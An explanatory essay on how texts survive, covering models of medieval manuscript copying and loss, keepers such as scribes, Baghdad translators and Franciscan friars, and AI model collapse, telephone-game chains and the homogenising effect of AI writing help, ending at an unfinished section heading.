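A manuscript from 1200 has had 250 more years to burn or rot than one from 1450, and nobody can copy a work after its last manuscript has gone. The unseen-species method doesn't account for either fact. In *On the transmission of texts*, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2026) instead simulated the history of French chivalric tales over 500 years. In their model, every manuscript has some chance each year of being copied (the copy rate) and some chance of disappearing (the loss rate). Copying stops after 250 years, around the time printing arrived and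 the tales went out of fashion. For the next 250 years, manuscripts only disappear, until modern libraries begin to protect them.

Nobody recorded the two rates, so Camps and colleagues looked for values that reproduced what scholars can observe, such as the number of surviving manuscripts of each work and the range of their ages. They did this under three assumptions about the period of copying.

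| Assumption | Copy rate ÷ loss rate | Works surviving | Manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rates stay constant | 2.3 | 42% | 1.4% |
| Each work gradually loses popularity | 2.4 | 66% | 4.4% |
| A crisis destroys half of all manuscripts midway | 2.6 | 48% | 3.3% |

In an earlier version of the model, from *On the Transmission of Texts* (2025) by the same researchers, manuscripts were copied at about twice the rate they were lost, and 40 to 50% of works and about 1% of manuscripts survived. Most of these results are below the upper limits for French in *Forgotten Books*, which are 54% of works and 5% of manuscripts, but in the version where works lose popularity, 66% of works survive. The figures also depend on which works are counted. A still earlier model, in *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (Camps and Randon-Furling, 2022), put the survival of Old French epics at only 22%.

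It may seem odd that so many works disappear when scribes make more than two copies for every manuscript lost. The reason is that a new work starts with one manuscript, and an accident can end it before anyone has copied it. Let x be the probability that a manuscript and everything copied from it eventually disappear, assuming that copying continues at a constant rate. The next event in the manuscript's history is either its loss or the making of a copy. After a copy there are two manuscripts, and both lines have to die out, which has probability x². Writing λ for the copy rate and μ for the loss rate:

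x = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)]·x²

When λ is larger than μ, the solution is x = μ/λ. If λ is 2.3 times μ, a work that starts with one manuscript has a 43% chance of dying out. If the author has three copies made at the start, the work dies out only if all three lines fail, and the chance falls to about 8%. For the same reason, works do best in the version of the simulation where their popularity fades, because scribes do more of their copying early on. Camps and colleagues mention that Hildegard of Bingen and Christine de Pizan supervised the copying of their own books, which would have been a sensible way to get early copies made.

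Once copying stops, a text's survival depends on how many copies exist and how quickly they disappear. The 2025 version puts the half-life of manuscripts, the time it takes for half of them to be lost, at 40 to 60 years. The 2026 version gives 20 to 35 years, but its loss rates of 0.9 to 1.4% a year imply about 50 to 77 years. The discrepancy appears to come from mistakenly using base-10 logarithms.

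Suppose that the half-life is 50 years and nobody copies a work for 250 years. That is five half-lives, so each manuscript has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving. A work with c copies survives with probability 1 − (31/32)^c, which comes to:

- 3% with one copy;
- 27% with ten copies;
- 96% with 100 copies.

With a half-life of 77 years, the chance of survival rises to about 11% for a work with one copy and 67% for a work with ten. A popular work can therefore survive a long period in which nobody cares about it, if enough copies exist at the start and no single fire could destroy most of them. A rare work probably needs someone to take an interest in it to survive.

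A surviving work may still differ from the original. Philologists, who study how texts are passed down, use shared copying mistakes to work out the family tree of a work's manuscripts. In the simulations, the latest manuscript from which all surviving copies descend was typically one to two copyings away from the author's original. Scholars can try to reconstruct that manuscript, but they usually cannot work back from it to what the author wrote.

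### How much was chance?

The model leaves out literary quality and readers' tastes but still reproduces several features of the real manuscripts. In 1928 the philologist Joseph Bédier noticed that nearly all the manuscript family trees in scholarly editions split into two branches at the root, and he suspected that editors were unconsciously causing this. The simulated trees, which involve no editors, split in two 57 to 67% of the time, compared with 77% of the real trees that Camps and colleagues collected. Random copying and loss can therefore account for much of the pattern.

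But chance does not explain everything. The most popular works have many more surviving copies than the model would produce. Real family trees are also more lopsided than simulated ones, and the dates of the manuscripts show rises and falls that fit changes in fashion, the Black Death and the Hundred Years' War. Camps and colleagues take these mismatches as signs that drift was not the only cause. Readers' preferences may have contributed, but so may authors' practice of making new works by rewriting old ones. The model leaves out both, so the mismatches do not by themselves prove that better-loved works survived.

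More old manuscripts also survive than one set of loss rates would predict. Godreau, Moins and colleagues calculate in *Why Do Older Books Survive (Sometimes)?* that, at those rates, a manuscript from 1450 would be 15 times as likely to survive as one from 1300. For as many to survive from around 1300 as we have, scribes would have had to copy most manuscripts several times a year, which is not plausible.

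Their solution is to divide manuscripts into two types. Rich collectors ordered handsome volumes with painted initials and kept them on shelves, where few people copied them. Other readers used small, plain books, which they copied often and wore out. A text would therefore spread through the plain books and survive in the expensive ones, even if collectors kept those for their gold and miniatures. So far Godreau and colleagues have tested only an extreme version, in which the handsome books never perish, and they do not yet know which surviving manuscripts belong to which type. But the idea fits other evidence. Camps and colleagues report in the 2025 version that 41% of the books in a 1487 catalogue of the Dukes of Burgundy's luxurious library were later lost, which is low by medieval standards.

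### Keepers who wanted something else

Most documented destruction of medieval books was practical rather than ideological, and the most common reason for getting rid of a book was ordinary wear, according to Mike Kestemont's 2026 essay *Hoe taai zijn boeken?* ("How tough are books?"). Parchment was strong, so people cut up old manuscripts to make boxes, tailors' measures and wrapping for meat, and bookbinders used strips of them to strengthen the spines of newer books. Part of the *Strengleikar*, a collection of Old Norse tales, survives because someone used it to stiffen a bishop's mitre.

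Even people hostile to an institution sometimes looked after its books. Both Henry VIII and the French revolutionaries broke up religious houses, but the French state took many of the books into national collections, while in England the closures scattered and destroyed many libraries. Camps and colleagues give losses of 72% in France and 91% in England, based on old catalogues. The French books had also spent another two and a half centuries in their original libraries, so the state's collecting does not explain all of the difference.

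#### Christian scribes and pagan authors

Christian monks and clergy copied most of the pagan Latin literature that we have. Latin was the language of the Church, and pupils who did not grow up speaking it needed good examples to learn from. In *On Christian Teaching*, Augustine had argued that Christians could take what was useful from pagan learning, just as the Israelites took gold and silver out of Egypt and left the idols behind.

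Schoolmasters taught from Virgil and Terence, and hundreds of medieval manuscripts of each survive. Catullus was less useful in a monastery school, and nearly all of his poems reached us through a single manuscript that turned up in Verona around 1300. But scribes also copied works they did not agree with and could not teach from. Lucretius argued that the soul dies with the body and that people should stop fearing the gods. His poem survives mainly through two ninth-century manuscripts, made when nearly every scribe in western Europe was a Christian.

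Scribes also scraped or washed old parchment so that they could write on it again. In the seventh century, someone erased a copy of Cicero's *On the Republic* and wrote Augustine's commentary on the Psalms over it. The book belonged to the monastery of Bobbio in Italy, and most of what we have of Cicero's text was unknown until Angelo Mai, a Vatican librarian, read the faint writing underneath in 1819. The scribes seem to have erased whatever texts they had least use for, whether pagan, like Cicero's, or Christian. In other manuscripts from Bobbio, scribes had erased parts of the Bible in Gothic, which few people in Italy could read by then.

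In the Greek-speaking east, Christian teachers used the ancient dramatists to teach good Greek. Euripides wrote about ninety plays, and nineteen survive under his name. Ten belonged to a selection read in schools. The other nine come from part of a complete edition in roughly alphabetical order, and their Greek titles all begin with letters from epsilon to kappa. So about half of the surviving plays were kept because they were useful for teaching, and the rest survive largely because their volumes of the edition happened to last.

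#### Translators in Baghdad

Between the eighth and tenth centuries, patrons in Baghdad under the Abbasid caliphs paid for Arabic translations of a large share of the Greek works then available on medicine, mathematics, astronomy and philosophy. Many of the patrons were Muslims, and many of the translators were Syriac-speaking Christians. The patrons wanted these works for treating patients, casting horoscopes and winning arguments. The caliph al-Mahdi, for example, commissioned a translation of Aristotle's *Topics*, a handbook on debating.

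Some translators went to great trouble to find texts. Hunayn ibn Ishaq, the most famous of them, searched Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt for a treatise by the Greek physician Galen, and found about half of it in Damascus. Three books of Apollonius's *Conics*, a major work of Greek geometry, and much of Galen's treatise on dissection survive only in Arabic translation.

The translators who put Greek works into Arabic largely ignored Homer and Greek drama. They had a rich poetic tradition of their own, and the ninth-century writer al-Jahiz argued that poetry loses its metre and beauty in translation. They did translate Aristotle's *Poetics*, because it came with the rest of his philosophy. But the translator, Abu Bishr Matta, had no experience of Greek theatre and rendered "tragedy" as poetry of praise and "comedy" as poetry of insult. Readers in Baghdad therefore had Aristotle's theory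 of tragedy but no tragedies to read, and could not easily tell what the theory was about. Greek drama did not depend on the translators, because schools in Constantinople were still using it. If only the translators had preserved Greek writing, we would probably have much of Greek medicine but almost no Greek plays.

#### Friars in Mexico and Yucatán

The Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún arrived in Mexico in 1529, a few years after the Spanish conquest, and spent decades recording the life of the Nahua, the people whose ancestors include the Aztecs. His *Florentine Codex* describes their gods, ceremonies, medicine and trades, as well as the conquest, in twelve books written in Nahuatl and Spanish. Sahagún wanted to end the old religion. In the prologue, he compares a preacher to a physician, who cannot treat a disease without knowing its causes, and explains that priests had to recognise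 idolatry to stamp it out.

Opposing the religion gave Sahagún a reason to describe it in detail, since a priest who did not know the ceremonies could not spot them. He made an extensive record of it while trying to end it as a living practice. Even that record was at risk, because in 1577 King Philip II ordered officials to collect Sahagún's writings and forbade further work on native customs. The *Codex* reached a wide readership only in the nineteenth century.

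Sahagún's motives were only partly hostile, however. He admired the formal speeches in which Nahua elders gave moral advice to their children, and devoted a whole book to these speeches. He also depended on Nahua elders to answer his questions and on Nahua scholars to write much of the text. The elders and scholars may have had their own reasons for wanting a full account, so crediting the *Codex* to a single keeper who rejected what it described would be misleading.

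Diego de Landa, a Franciscan in Yucatán, both destroyed Maya culture and recorded it. In 1562, during a campaign against idolatry in which friars tortured large numbers of Maya people, he had their books burned in the town of Maní. A few years later, he wrote an account of Maya life, the *Relación de las cosas de Yucatán*. He wrote that the books contained superstition and the devil's lies, and that the Maya were deeply distressed by the burning. Kestemont calls the burnings gruesomely effective, and only four Maya books from before the conquest are known today.

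Yet Landa's account describes the Maya calendar and includes what he took to be the Maya alphabet. A Maya informant had actually written down signs for syllables that sounded like the names of the Spanish letters. In 1952 the Soviet linguist Yuri Knorozov used this list to show that Maya writing was partly phonetic, which helped scholars read the inscriptions again, along with the few books that had not been burned.

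### Curiosity about dead cultures

The scribes, translators and friars all had some practical purpose. People may also want to know about a vanished culture for its own sake, as most archaeologists do. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that such curiosity is rare in the *Palladium* essay *Will Future Civilizations Bother to Excavate Our Remains?*, referring to the systematic study of old sites and objects. Landau-Taylor accepts that every civilization studies the past and reads the texts its ancestors handed down.

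Landau-Taylor knows of only two sustained traditions of this kind apart from modern archaeology, which took shape in Europe in the eighteenth century. In the sixth century BC, the kings of Babylon excavated temples that had been in ruins for over a thousand years, to rebuild them exactly. A priestess at Ur, Ennigaldi, kept what may be the earliest known museum, with a label for one of its objects. About 1,500 years later, scholars in Song dynasty China collected ancient bronze vessels and published catalogues of their inscriptions, partly so that the court could revive the ancient rites. Both groups were studying what they regarded as their own past and had a religious use for what they found.

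The Babylonian tradition of archaeology seems to have ended when the Persians conquered Babylon. The Persians let their subjects worship as they pleased, but they had no reason to pay for expensive temple restorations. Landau-Taylor also doesn't expect wealth to guarantee that archaeology continues, because the Song were much richer than the Babylonians but seem to have studied ancient objects less thoroughly.

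Two precedents are few, but they come from one writer's survey, and other traditions of collecting could easily have vanished without leaving evidence. Landau-Taylor also leaves out scattered individuals, who can sometimes save a great deal, as George Low did when he wrote down "Hildina" without an academic discipline behind him. But Landau-Taylor seems right that difficult recovery work needs trained people and someone to pay them. The clay tablets of the Assyrian royal library at Nineveh lay in the ground for some 2,400 years, and for most of that time nobody could read them. The tablets survived because clay is durable, but people can read the *Epic of Gilgamesh* again only because nineteenth-century scholars cared enough to dig them up and work out the script.

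### How far the comparison with AI goes

These cases suggest that keepers can preserve a culture's works without sharing its values. Christian scribes preserved Lucretius, and a friar who wanted to abolish Nahua religion produced one of the best records of it. But the keepers' purposes affected what survived. Scholars in Baghdad preserved much more medicine than drama. Scribes made many copies of easy school texts, while the survival of other works depended on luck.

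These keepers were all human, which weakens the comparison with AI. Galen's medical writing was useful in Baghdad because people there had the same bodies and many of the same diseases as his patients in Rome. Augustine, who worried about the influence of pagan poetry, also remembered weeping as a boy over the death of Dido in Virgil's *Aeneid*. A person can reject the beliefs in a book and still enjoy the story, or recognise a father's advice to his son. An AI system might have some of these responses, since it learns from human writing, but we can't assume it would.

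Texts kept for their usefulness can also stop being useful. The translators needed Galen because they had no better medicine, but physicians today have no practical reason to read him. People now keep his works mainly out of interest in history, the kind of motive Landau-Taylor thinks is uncommon. An AI system that knew more than people about every practical subject would need old books for instruction even less. It might still have a use for them as evidence about human beings, as Sahagún did, but that use might not require keeping every poem.

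AI systems might have less reason than medieval scribes to destroy old texts. A scribe who wanted parchment for a psalter had a reason to erase Cicero, but storing one more text on a computer costs very little. Someone does still have to maintain the archive.

The historical sample of keepers is also biased. We know about unsympathetic people who preserved something, because their manuscripts survive, but those who kept nothing have mostly left no trace. Statistics cannot always correct for this. The formula that gave 372 lost European tales divides by the number of works that survive in exactly two copies. The four surviving Maya books are all different works, so applying the formula to them would require dividing by zero.

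## What is lost when AI models copy from other models?

A computer can repeatedly copy the text of the song "Hildina" without changing a letter. But an AI model trained on the text, like a person taught the song, may later produce something different. So even if every file survives, models can lose the ability to recite, explain or imitate what the files contain.

AI models can copy from other models when developers train a new model on text that an older one wrote, or when people pass a text through a series of models that each rewrite it, with no training in between.

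### Rare words in a lineage of models

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in a lineage of models, and rare material disappears first. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought it to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which found that indiscriminate training on model output causes "irreversible defects" in later models. Le (2026) later treated collapse as a problem of cultural transmission in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, drawing on Henrich's work on lost skills.

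Le's main experiments use a very simple model that chooses each word largely by counting which words followed the previous two in its training text. Le trained the first model on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from either Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. That model wrote a text of the same length, which Le used to train the next one, and so on for twelve generations. In some lineages, part of each training text came from the human author. The table shows how many of the first training text's rare words, meaning those outside the book's 1,000 most common, were left at the end.

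| Training text for each generation | Rare words left, Darwin | Rare words left, Melville |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 18% |
| 10% human text | 49% | 47% |
| 30% human text | 75% | 73% |
| 50% human text | 86% | 87% |
| Every earlier text, including the original | 100% | 100% |

The first Darwin model wrote clumsy but recognisable Victorian prose. By the twelfth generation, the lineage without human text produced strings such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

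Random drift explains these losses almost completely. Le repeated the experiment without the models, drawing words at random in proportion to how often they occurred in the previous text. The results were never more than three percentage points from those of the real lineages, though Le had not adjusted the calculation to fit them.

The arithmetic is the same as for songs. A word that occurs once in a 30,000-word text has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next one. If it appears, it may appear once or several times, and the following generation is sampled from that text. Over twelve generations, a word that starts with one occurrence has about a 14% chance of surviving, compared with about 25% for two occurrences and 77% for ten. Most rare words in a short text occur only once or twice, so a survival rate of around 20% is about what we would expect.

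Le also gives a general formula for the share of knowledge that a lineage retains. Let q be the share that the current model has. For each item, φ is the probability that the human part of the next training text supplies it, σ is the probability that copying from the current model transmits it, and u is the probability that it stops being true in the meantime. Then:

next q = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q

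The first term is what people supply. The second is what comes through from the previous model and is still true. If φ, σ and u stay the same, q settles at

q* = φ ÷ [1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u)]

If human text supplies 15% of the rare words, copying transmits 80% of the others, and nothing in the world changes, the lineage settles at about 47% of the rare words. In the Darwin lineage with 10% human text, the human text alone supplied 15% of the rare words, and the lineage kept 49%.

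The formula works less well without human text. If σ is 0.8 and φ is zero, only 7% of the words should remain after twelve generations, but the Darwin lineage kept 20%. The rarest words disappear first and the remaining words are easier to transmit, so σ does not stay constant. Le therefore relies on the drift calculation for word counts.

The "fresh" text in these lineages came from the same book as the original, so adding 10% of it was more like rereading Darwin in every generation than like reading what people have written since. The result therefore doesn't show that a little new human writing is enough to protect old culture. New human text does not help preserve a tradition that people no longer write about. In that case φ is zero, and if σ is constant and u is also zero, the share left after t generations is σ^t, just as for a song passed along a single line of pupils. Preserving the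 tradition would then require keeping the old texts and continuing to train models on them.

In Le's experiment, keeping every earlier text prevented the loss of rare words, though this was partly guaranteed because the original stayed in the collection. The models still became somewhat worse at predicting unseen passages by the same author. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 30 to 40%, compared with increases of four to nearly eight times in the lineages trained only on model output. The added model-written texts presumably diluted the original. A tradition could likewise remain in the training data while models became less fluent in it.

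Le also tested OPT-125m, a small language model already trained on a large amount of human text. After ten generations of training on model output alone, the lineage kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% expected from drift. Each generation started from OPT's original weights, which probably supplied many of the words that would otherwise have been lost.

### What filters select

Developers usually filter model-written text before training on it. Le compares these filters to the rules people use to decide whom to copy. Most of the filters Le tested are conformist, meaning they favour whatever is common.

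The conformist filters usually increased the loss of rare words. When Le kept the half of OPT's output that the model rated most probable, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. Filters that selected for resemblance to human writing did no better with the word-counting models. When Le scored sentences by how closely they matched a separate sample from the same book, only 1 to 3% of the rare words remained after twelve generations. Any one human sample contains few of the rare words, so a sentence can score well without containing any.

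A filter that favoured rare words instead kept about half of them, but it also kept the errors around them, because rarity alone does not distinguish a dialect word from a garbled one. As a result, the models became worse at predicting human text than they would have been with no filter.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) examined which parts of a language disappear first. They used two larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and trained each generation on 50,000 passages written by the previous one, always starting from the original weights. In some lineages, a stronger filter kept the 70% of passages that did best on three tests: whether a program could answer questions from the passage, whether the passage's statements were consistent, and whether a summary could preserve its meaning. In other lineages, they kept a random 70% of passages or all of them.

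Without a filter, sentence patterns that depend on context disappeared first, including rhetorical questions and clefts, which emphasize one part of a sentence ("It was the earl who carried her off"). They lasted about four generations on average, compared with almost nine for basic sentence structures. Uncommon irregular verbs became regular, with "wrung" turning into "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" lasted much longer. The number of irregular forms in English fell by 43% over ten generations. German and Turkish also became more regular.

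The order of loss closely matches published data on people, who also tend to regularise uncommon forms when they pass a language on. The tendency to lose rare forms is therefore not unique to machines, although ten generations of models could follow one another much more quickly than ten generations of speakers.

Random filtering made almost no difference. With the task-based filter, irregular forms fell by only 15%, and the models kept using a wider range of sentence patterns. The filter also helped maintain the tendency of sentences with similar meanings to have similar forms. In the unfiltered LLaMA-2 lineage, this tendency strengthened for three generations and then fell well below its starting level, while filtering kept it above that level throughout. Guo and colleagues compare this to laboratory studies of invented languages, which degenerate when people only learn them but stay expressive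 when people also use them to communicate.

This filter kept passages that conveyed information well, and rare forms survived as a side effect, much as schoolmasters preserved Virgil in order to teach Latin. But "Hildina" would probably have failed all three tests, since even William Henry barely understood it. A filter like this might preserve the variety of English but discard the only text in a language that nobody can read.

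The experiments also used models from 2023 and only one mixture of tests. Guo and colleagues point out that a different mixture might preserve different features.

### Outdated answers and old knowledge

Texts also go out of date. To study this, Le invented 2,000 people living in 50 cities and let some of them move between generations. In each generation, OPT-125m learned from a mixture of human-style text giving everyone's current city and text from the previous model. Some lineages of models restarted from OPT's original weights every time, while others continued from the previous model's weights. Le then asked the models where each person lived and counted an answer as outdated if it named a city the person had since left.

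These are the results with 30% human-style text, averaged over generations six to ten:

| Chance of moving per generation | Restarted: correct | Restarted: outdated | Inherited: correct | Inherited: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Models trained entirely on current text were right 52 to 55% of the time and gave outdated answers at most 3% of the time. Models that inherited weights did much better when nothing changed, because each one added to what the last had learned, but they gave many more outdated answers when people moved often.

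An engineer would count these as errors, but an archivist might be pleased to find them. If a village changes how it celebrates weddings, a model that still describes the old ceremony is wrong about the village today and may be right about its past. Le's formula treats such knowledge as lost, because it multiplies by the probability that an item is still true. A second formula tracks the share of outdated answers, z:

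next z = (1 − φ) × σ × (u × q + z)

It adds the newly outdated items (u × q) to those already outdated, then keeps only the ones that copying transmits and current human text does not replace.

More human text therefore makes an outdated answer disappear faster, so the fresh data that keeps a model up to date can also crowd out what it knew about the past. If φ is 0.15 and σ is 0.8, an already outdated answer has about a 31% chance of lasting three more generations. Raising φ to 0.6 reduces that to about 3%. The formula describes restarted lineages better than those that inherit weights, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

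An outdated answer still preserves the past poorly if the model presents it as current. The archivist would want to know both ceremonies and when each was used. Le's test counted only the most probable city, so it could not show whether a model that gave the new city also retained the old one. A model trained on records that include dates might be able to give both.

Inheriting weights doesn't preserve everything better, either. Le also tested models on abstracts of research papers about language processing, written after OPT's original training. When 30% of the training text was human, models that restarted from the original weights each generation gave rare words about 1.6 times less probability than a model trained wholly on human text. Models that inherited their weights gave rare words about 2.3 times less, and were still getting worse in the tenth generation. Continued training seems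 to have gradually removed knowledge in the original weights that the other lineages recovered at each restart. This suggests that keeping old models, as well as old texts, could be useful, although an old model contains no information about what came after it.

### How likely is collapse in practice?

Le's largest model has 125 million weights, and Guo and colleagues used models with about seven billion. All of these are small by today's standards. Larger models may remember rare material better. Le predicts that they will still lose rare knowledge, but leaves this for others to test.

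These lineages are also more isolated than commercial ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping real human data in the training set as the standard precaution. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that models inevitably collapse without real data but remain stable with a high enough proportion of it. Companies seldom publish their exact data mixtures, so outsiders cannot easily check how close they are to either case. Le's separate results for restarted and inherited weights add to the uncertainty. *SIGMA* (2026), which compares the same two designs, describes inheritance as closer to real practice.

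Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues have argued since 2025 that much of the alarm about model collapse is misplaced. Guo and colleagues report that Schaeffer's group counted eight definitions of the term in the literature, which differ in what they require. For instance, a lineage of models might lose its rarest words without its average performance getting steadily worse. Schaeffer's group also objects that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports the related point that the damage may be milder in more realistic training.

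One such assumption is that developers throw away the old data in each generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that collapse does not occur when developers add model-written data to the original human data instead of replacing it. Le's results for lineages that kept every earlier text are consistent with this. But *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% of model-written data can halt progress.

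These findings conflict less than they seem to. Gerstgrasser's result concerns preventing runaway deterioration, while Dohmatob's concerns whether a model keeps improving with more data. A model could stop improving without losing anything it already had. Deterioration matters more for preserving culture, and the evidence that accumulation prevents it is fairly reassuring.

It is less reassuring for small traditions, because an average can hide losses. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) studied models that learn to follow instructions partly from examples they write themselves. Training on these examples improved several skills that were already strong, including money and finance, and tended to weaken those with little support in the data. If the same pattern held for languages, which the experiment did not cover any more than it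 covered folklore, a model would get better at English and worse at Faroese while its overall score barely changed. Definitions of collapse based on average performance would miss this loss.

Retaining human data also helps only with the material someone chose to retain. A developer could keep billions of human-written pages and still leave out the one that contains "Hildina". And people have to keep writing new pages, which Le thinks they may have less reason to do if they can ask a model instead.

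### A text passed from model to model

Models can also change a text without any retraining. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a human-written text to a model, passed its version to a fresh instance of the same model, and continued for 50 steps. They ran five of these chains for every combination of six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions, which were to rephrase the text without altering its meaning, to write something inspired by it, or to continue it.

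The researchers measured how rude, positive, difficult and long each version was. To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line relating a text's final value to its original one:

final value = I + s × original value

If s is 1, differences between the original texts survive in full, and if s is 0, every text ends up in the same place. For values in between, repeating the process brings texts closer each time to I ÷ (1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this value the position of the attractor and 1 − s its strength.

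Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, with I = 0.4 and s = 0.5. The attractor is then at 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 reaches 0 after 50 steps, 0.4 after 100 and 0.6 after 150.

Attraction was weakest when models rephrased the text, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. Rudeness had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell to almost nothing. That is useful for making chatbots polite, but a bawdy song or a traditional exchange of insults might not survive many retellings.

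Models also differed in how they changed texts, with GPT-3.5 tending to shorten them, for example, and GPT-4o-mini lengthening them. This fits Sperber's account of attractors. A model trained on many versions of *Little Red Riding Hood* might well restore a missing rescue, as human listeners do, but it could also add cheerfulness that no version had.

The measurements do not show how much of a story survived. A retelling could match the original's length and mood but leave out a main character. The texts also did not always converge on a single attractor. For two of the Llama models, the positivity of the texts clustered around two different values.

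Geng and colleagues asked models to rephrase sentences over and over, and found that whether the wording kept changing depended partly on how the models chose each word. When the models always chose the most probable next word, they usually fell into a short loop. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models chose partly at random, most chains of rephrasings were still producing new sentences after 450 steps.

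Geng and colleagues conclude that repeated rewriting can increase diversity as well as reduce it. This is true if we measure diversity by counting different sentences, but an increase in that count does not mean that more has been preserved. A hundred paraphrases of a line of poetry may vary widely in wording and still not include the line itself.

#### Does the instruction create the result?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) criticises much of the research that uses groups of models to simulate human societies. It reviews 576 simulations from 350 papers. Six recent models examined the simulations' instructions and classified about half as steering the outcome. The paper also faults paraphrasing chains like those of Perez and colleagues because the models have no lasting memory. People who pass on a rumour remember it, connect it with what they already believe and retell it, rather than rewriting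 a text in front of them.

The paper's telephone-game experiment repeats an earlier study in which fifteen models passed on a message. The earlier researchers told the models to relay it "as accurately as possible," and it stayed fairly intact. Without that instruction, the message changed faster, so the instruction explains the earlier fidelity.

The drift without the instruction did not differ significantly from the drift when models were told to be inaccurate. The two may still differ, because the comparison was small and its result came close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

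The objection matters most to researchers who want to draw conclusions about people. Someone who wants to preserve a text can ask for accuracy, and the experiment suggests that this helps. But accuracy then depends on whoever writes the instruction. If a company asks its models for a lively summary, each retelling may depart further from the original even though nobody intended to change the story.

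#### Groups of models

Stories can also become more alike when models exchange them. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) had groups of ten models make up stories and then write new ones based on their neighbours' versions. After ten generations, the stories within a group were more similar to one another and less similar to the group's first stories. This happened fastest when every model received stories from all the others. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they ran only five simulations of each arrangement.

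In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran much longer conversations, some with recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Three copies of a model talked for up to 1,000 rounds with no assigned topic. They kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving far from where it began. Separate conversations also remained fairly similar to one another. The researchers call this semantic collapse. Reddit discussions matched by topic and length covered a wider range of meanings.

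The researchers tried thirteen kinds of intervention, including mixing different models, changing the instructions, removing memory and inserting random disturbances. None reliably widened the range of coherent ideas. Making word choice much more random increased one model's vocabulary about 36-fold while its range of meaning shrank. Rewarding diversity directly made separate conversations less alike, but only because each degenerated into different nonsense. A single model responding to its own output showed a similar slowdown, so conversation among several models may not be the cause.

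One badly chosen instruction is unlikely to explain the effect, since Kong and colleagues also tested six other sets of instructions. But the setting was unusual because the models had no task and no access to outside information. The researchers also tested most of the interventions in only three conversations per model over 200 rounds.

These conversations are also better evidence about invention than about preservation, because nobody asked the models to preserve anything. Staying close to the starting point counts as a failure to explore, but it might have been the goal if the conversation had started from a ballad. The loss of rare words is more relevant to preservation. Many of the rare words used early on dropped out of the conversation, while the common ones continued to appear. Counting words would have hidden this loss, because new words kept arriving and the total vocabulary grew.

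Kong and colleagues suggest that the two ways of copying could reinforce each other. Text that developers collect from conversations like these may already have lost variety before training begins, and the next model could narrow it further. They did not train a model on their transcripts, so they could not measure the combined effect.

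## Is AI making new art, stories and language more alike?

People usually ask a model for an idea, a draft or a better wording and then decide what to keep. The result may well be better than what they would have written alone. But if millions of people use the same few models, their writing could become more alike, and nobody would notice by reading one piece at a time.

### Better stories that resemble one another

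An early experiment found that getting story ideas from AI made individual stories more creative but also more like one another. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to GPT-4.

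Stories by writers with access to five AI-generated ideas scored 8% higher for novelty than stories by people working without them, and 9% higher for usefulness, meaning how well the story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a publishable book. Writers who did poorly on a separate creativity test gained the most, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser compared the stories using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 if the texts are nearly the same and close to 0 if they have little in common. On a 100-point version of this scale, access to AI ideas moved a story 0.7 to 0.9 points closer to the average story in its group. The scores of unassisted stories spanned only about 8 points, so the shift was around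 a tenth of the range. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the AI while readers as a group get a narrower choice of stories.

Later studies have mostly found the same. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools 28 studies with 8,214 participants and reports that ideas are 0.86 standard deviations less diverse when people work with AI. If diversity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted result is less diverse than about 80% of unassisted ones. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did.

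In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had AI write stories without people, then put people back one role at a time. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh instance of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage. Judges gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human ones 4.35. But the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt was 0.81 for AI and 0.47 for people. Two AI stories written separately even had the same plot, about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

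The researchers also had a language model classify what each contributor did to the story. People dropped or transformed parts of the plot much more often than the AI, which mainly paraphrased and elaborated. One person revising a draft about a young man sleeping on a bench turned him into an AI waking to its first thoughts. So some of the variety in the human stories came from people not preserving what the previous writer had written. But the researchers had asked everyone to be creative, not to stay faithful to the earlier draft.

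### Do different models give the same answers?

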